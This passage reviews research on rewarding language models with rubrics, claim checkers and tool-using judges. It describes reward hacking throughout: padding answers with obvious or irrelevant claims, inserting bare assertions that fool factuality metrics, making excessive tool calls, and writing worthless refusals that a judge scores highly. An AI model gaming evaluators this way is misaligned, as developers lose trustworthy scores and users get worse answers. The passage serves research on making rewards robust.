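An overall score can hide losses on particular qualities. Xia, Xu and Shi found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) that as a model's total rubric score rose, its scores on some parts of the rubric fell, because the model favoured the qualities that more criteria covered. They reduced the problem by comparing answers with each other on each quality separately.

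Another approach makes the rubric less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Without dropout, an 8B model's score on new medical questions kept rising to 72% when graded by GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, but peaked at 31.2% and then declined when graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the model's average Claude-graded score late in training to 57.4%, compared with 50.4% without dropout.

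However, the model trained on the full science rubric had reached 67.5% earlier, so stopping at the right time would have helped more. Finding that time usually requires a better judge, and Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main training runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the best score from their panel of stronger judges.

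### Checking claims one at a time

A claim-level checker splits a text into claims and looks for evidence for each one, in a source or on the web. Factual precision is the share of claims with support. It's a useful measure, but a writer can raise it without correcting any errors. If 3 of a summary's 10 claims are false, its precision is 70%, and adding 20 obvious true claims raises it to 90%. *Core* (2024) found that summaries with deliberate errors could outscore clean ones in this way. When only informative claims counted, and each counted once, the summaries with errors scored lower than the clean ones.

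Adding sentences with no facts in them can also raise a checker's score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic checkers, including small models trained to compare a summary with its source. Adding a fixed phrase about the document, or a bare assertion that the summary agreed with it, raised the scores from most of the specialised checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one example they picked out, such an assertion raised the score for a claim about a games console from 0.33 to 0.76. UniEval, which had resisted the short phrases that Raina and colleagues searched for, was among the checkers affected.

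The most robust checker in this test was GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt, so replacing a general LLM judge with a specialised model doesn't necessarily make a score harder to manipulate. But GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles altered to contradict well-known facts, in 3.1% of cases it preferred a summary that was true but unsupported by the article. With accurate articles, it preferred a false and unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases.

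In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested a claim checker and a judge together by training an 8B model to answer factual questions. The reward had up to three parts: precision, detail (the number of supported claims), and a bonus if an LLM judge preferred the answer to the original model's. The table averages results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, decided the win rates.

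| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

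Training on precision alone made the answers more accurate but less useful. In an early experiment, a model that was asked about a particular lawyer gave his profession and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points.

The last two rows show the effect of changing the weights. The reward for detail was the weight times log(1 + number of supported claims), and satisfying the judge added a bonus of 0.1. With the low weight of 0.01, going from 15 supported claims to 45 adds about 0.01 (using natural logarithms), so relevance affects the score far more than length does. With the high weight of 0.1, the same padding adds about 0.11, slightly more than the judge's entire bonus.

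Later work casts doubt on how well this kind of training improves factuality in general. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Chen and colleagues'. They couldn't fully reproduce the published results of any method, and on a common benchmark none significantly outperformed the untrained model overall. They gave Chen and colleagues' method only a tenth of its original training, so this isn't a fair test of the full method. Still, 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Across the methods that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. A developer who needs relevant answers therefore has to check relevance as well as truth, and checking relevance usually requires a judge.

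### Judges that call tools

A developer can let the judge run the checks itself instead of combining separate scores. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), tools can supply missing knowledge, locate evidence in a long record, test correctness, or let the judge investigate step by step. The judge then decides how the results affect the grade.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gave LLM judges web search and code execution. In one test, the judges chose between two long factual answers, one with errors added. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time without the tools and 81% with them. With the more detailed Arena-Hard prompt, the tools raised its accuracy only from 78% to 80%. So the better prompt alone gave most of the improvement that the tools gave. Across all the paper's tests,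 the tools helped often but not always.

A judge may need training to use a tool well. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that letting untrained Qwen3 models run code improved their average accuracy by less than 1% or made it worse. The researchers then trained the models to use the tool, with a reward that acted as a partial gate. A wrong verdict earned nothing, and a correct one earned only a tenth of the full reward if the judge's code failed or its output had the wrong format.

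One task asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. An untrained judge counted by reading and found 23 in one response and 20 in the other, then chose the second, saying it had more. The trained judge wrote a short program that counted 58 and 60. It also found that the second response wasn't entirely in capitals, so it correctly chose the first. The tool-using judge did better on reasoning and following instructions than a judge trained on the same data without code, but slightly worse on chat and safety, where there is less to compute.

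Neither study tested responses written to manipulate the judge. Tools should help the judge catch false claims that it decides to check, but the response can influence which claims it checks. In Findeis and colleagues' system, a model reads each response to decide which tools to run, and a model makes the final choice after seeing the responses and the tool results. Persuasive text could affect either step. In an earlier example, a judge reading code noticed an error and still called the program correct, and a judge shown a failed test could do the same. If the developer's program runs the tests and applies a gate, the judge can't ignore the result.

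### Whether easy checks crowd out what matters

One objection to adding checks is that a model will learn to satisfy them at the expense of everything else. This can happen even when the checks are exact and there is no judge to persuade. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward counted how many of the necessary calls the model made, but didn't penalise extra ones. The model made 98% of the necessary calls by making about 18 calls per question, when about 3 were enough. In 97% of cases it used up its allowance of calls without answering.

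On the other hand, a criterion can still be manipulated when no checker covers it. Models trained against a single overall judge score learned to write worthless refusals that earned nearly full marks. Chen and colleagues found that the judge made answers more relevant and the claim checker made them more accurate, but they didn't train a model with the judge alone, so their results show more clearly that a checker needs a judge than that a judge needs a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

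The crowding-out problem seems worst when each extra item earns more reward. A word limit avoids this problem if it works as a gate, because a summary gains nothing by being 80 words long instead of 95. In the chemistry experiment, adding a penalty for unnecessary calls reduced the model's calls to about 3 per question and ended its failures to answer. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics by requiring each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, and reports less reward hacking.

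This solution is more reliable in chemistry than in medical advice. The chemistry questions came with a list of the right calls, so a program could identify the unnecessary ones. In a medical answer, a language model has to decide whether a sentence is necessary, and a writer can try to make padding look essential. The developer also needs a way to notice when padding fools the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the coverage score rose while the advice got worse, and the physicians' criteria revealed the problem partly because training had never rewarded meeting them. A developer can catch crowding out in a similar way by keeping some criteria out of the reward, as long as nobody later adds them to the training score.
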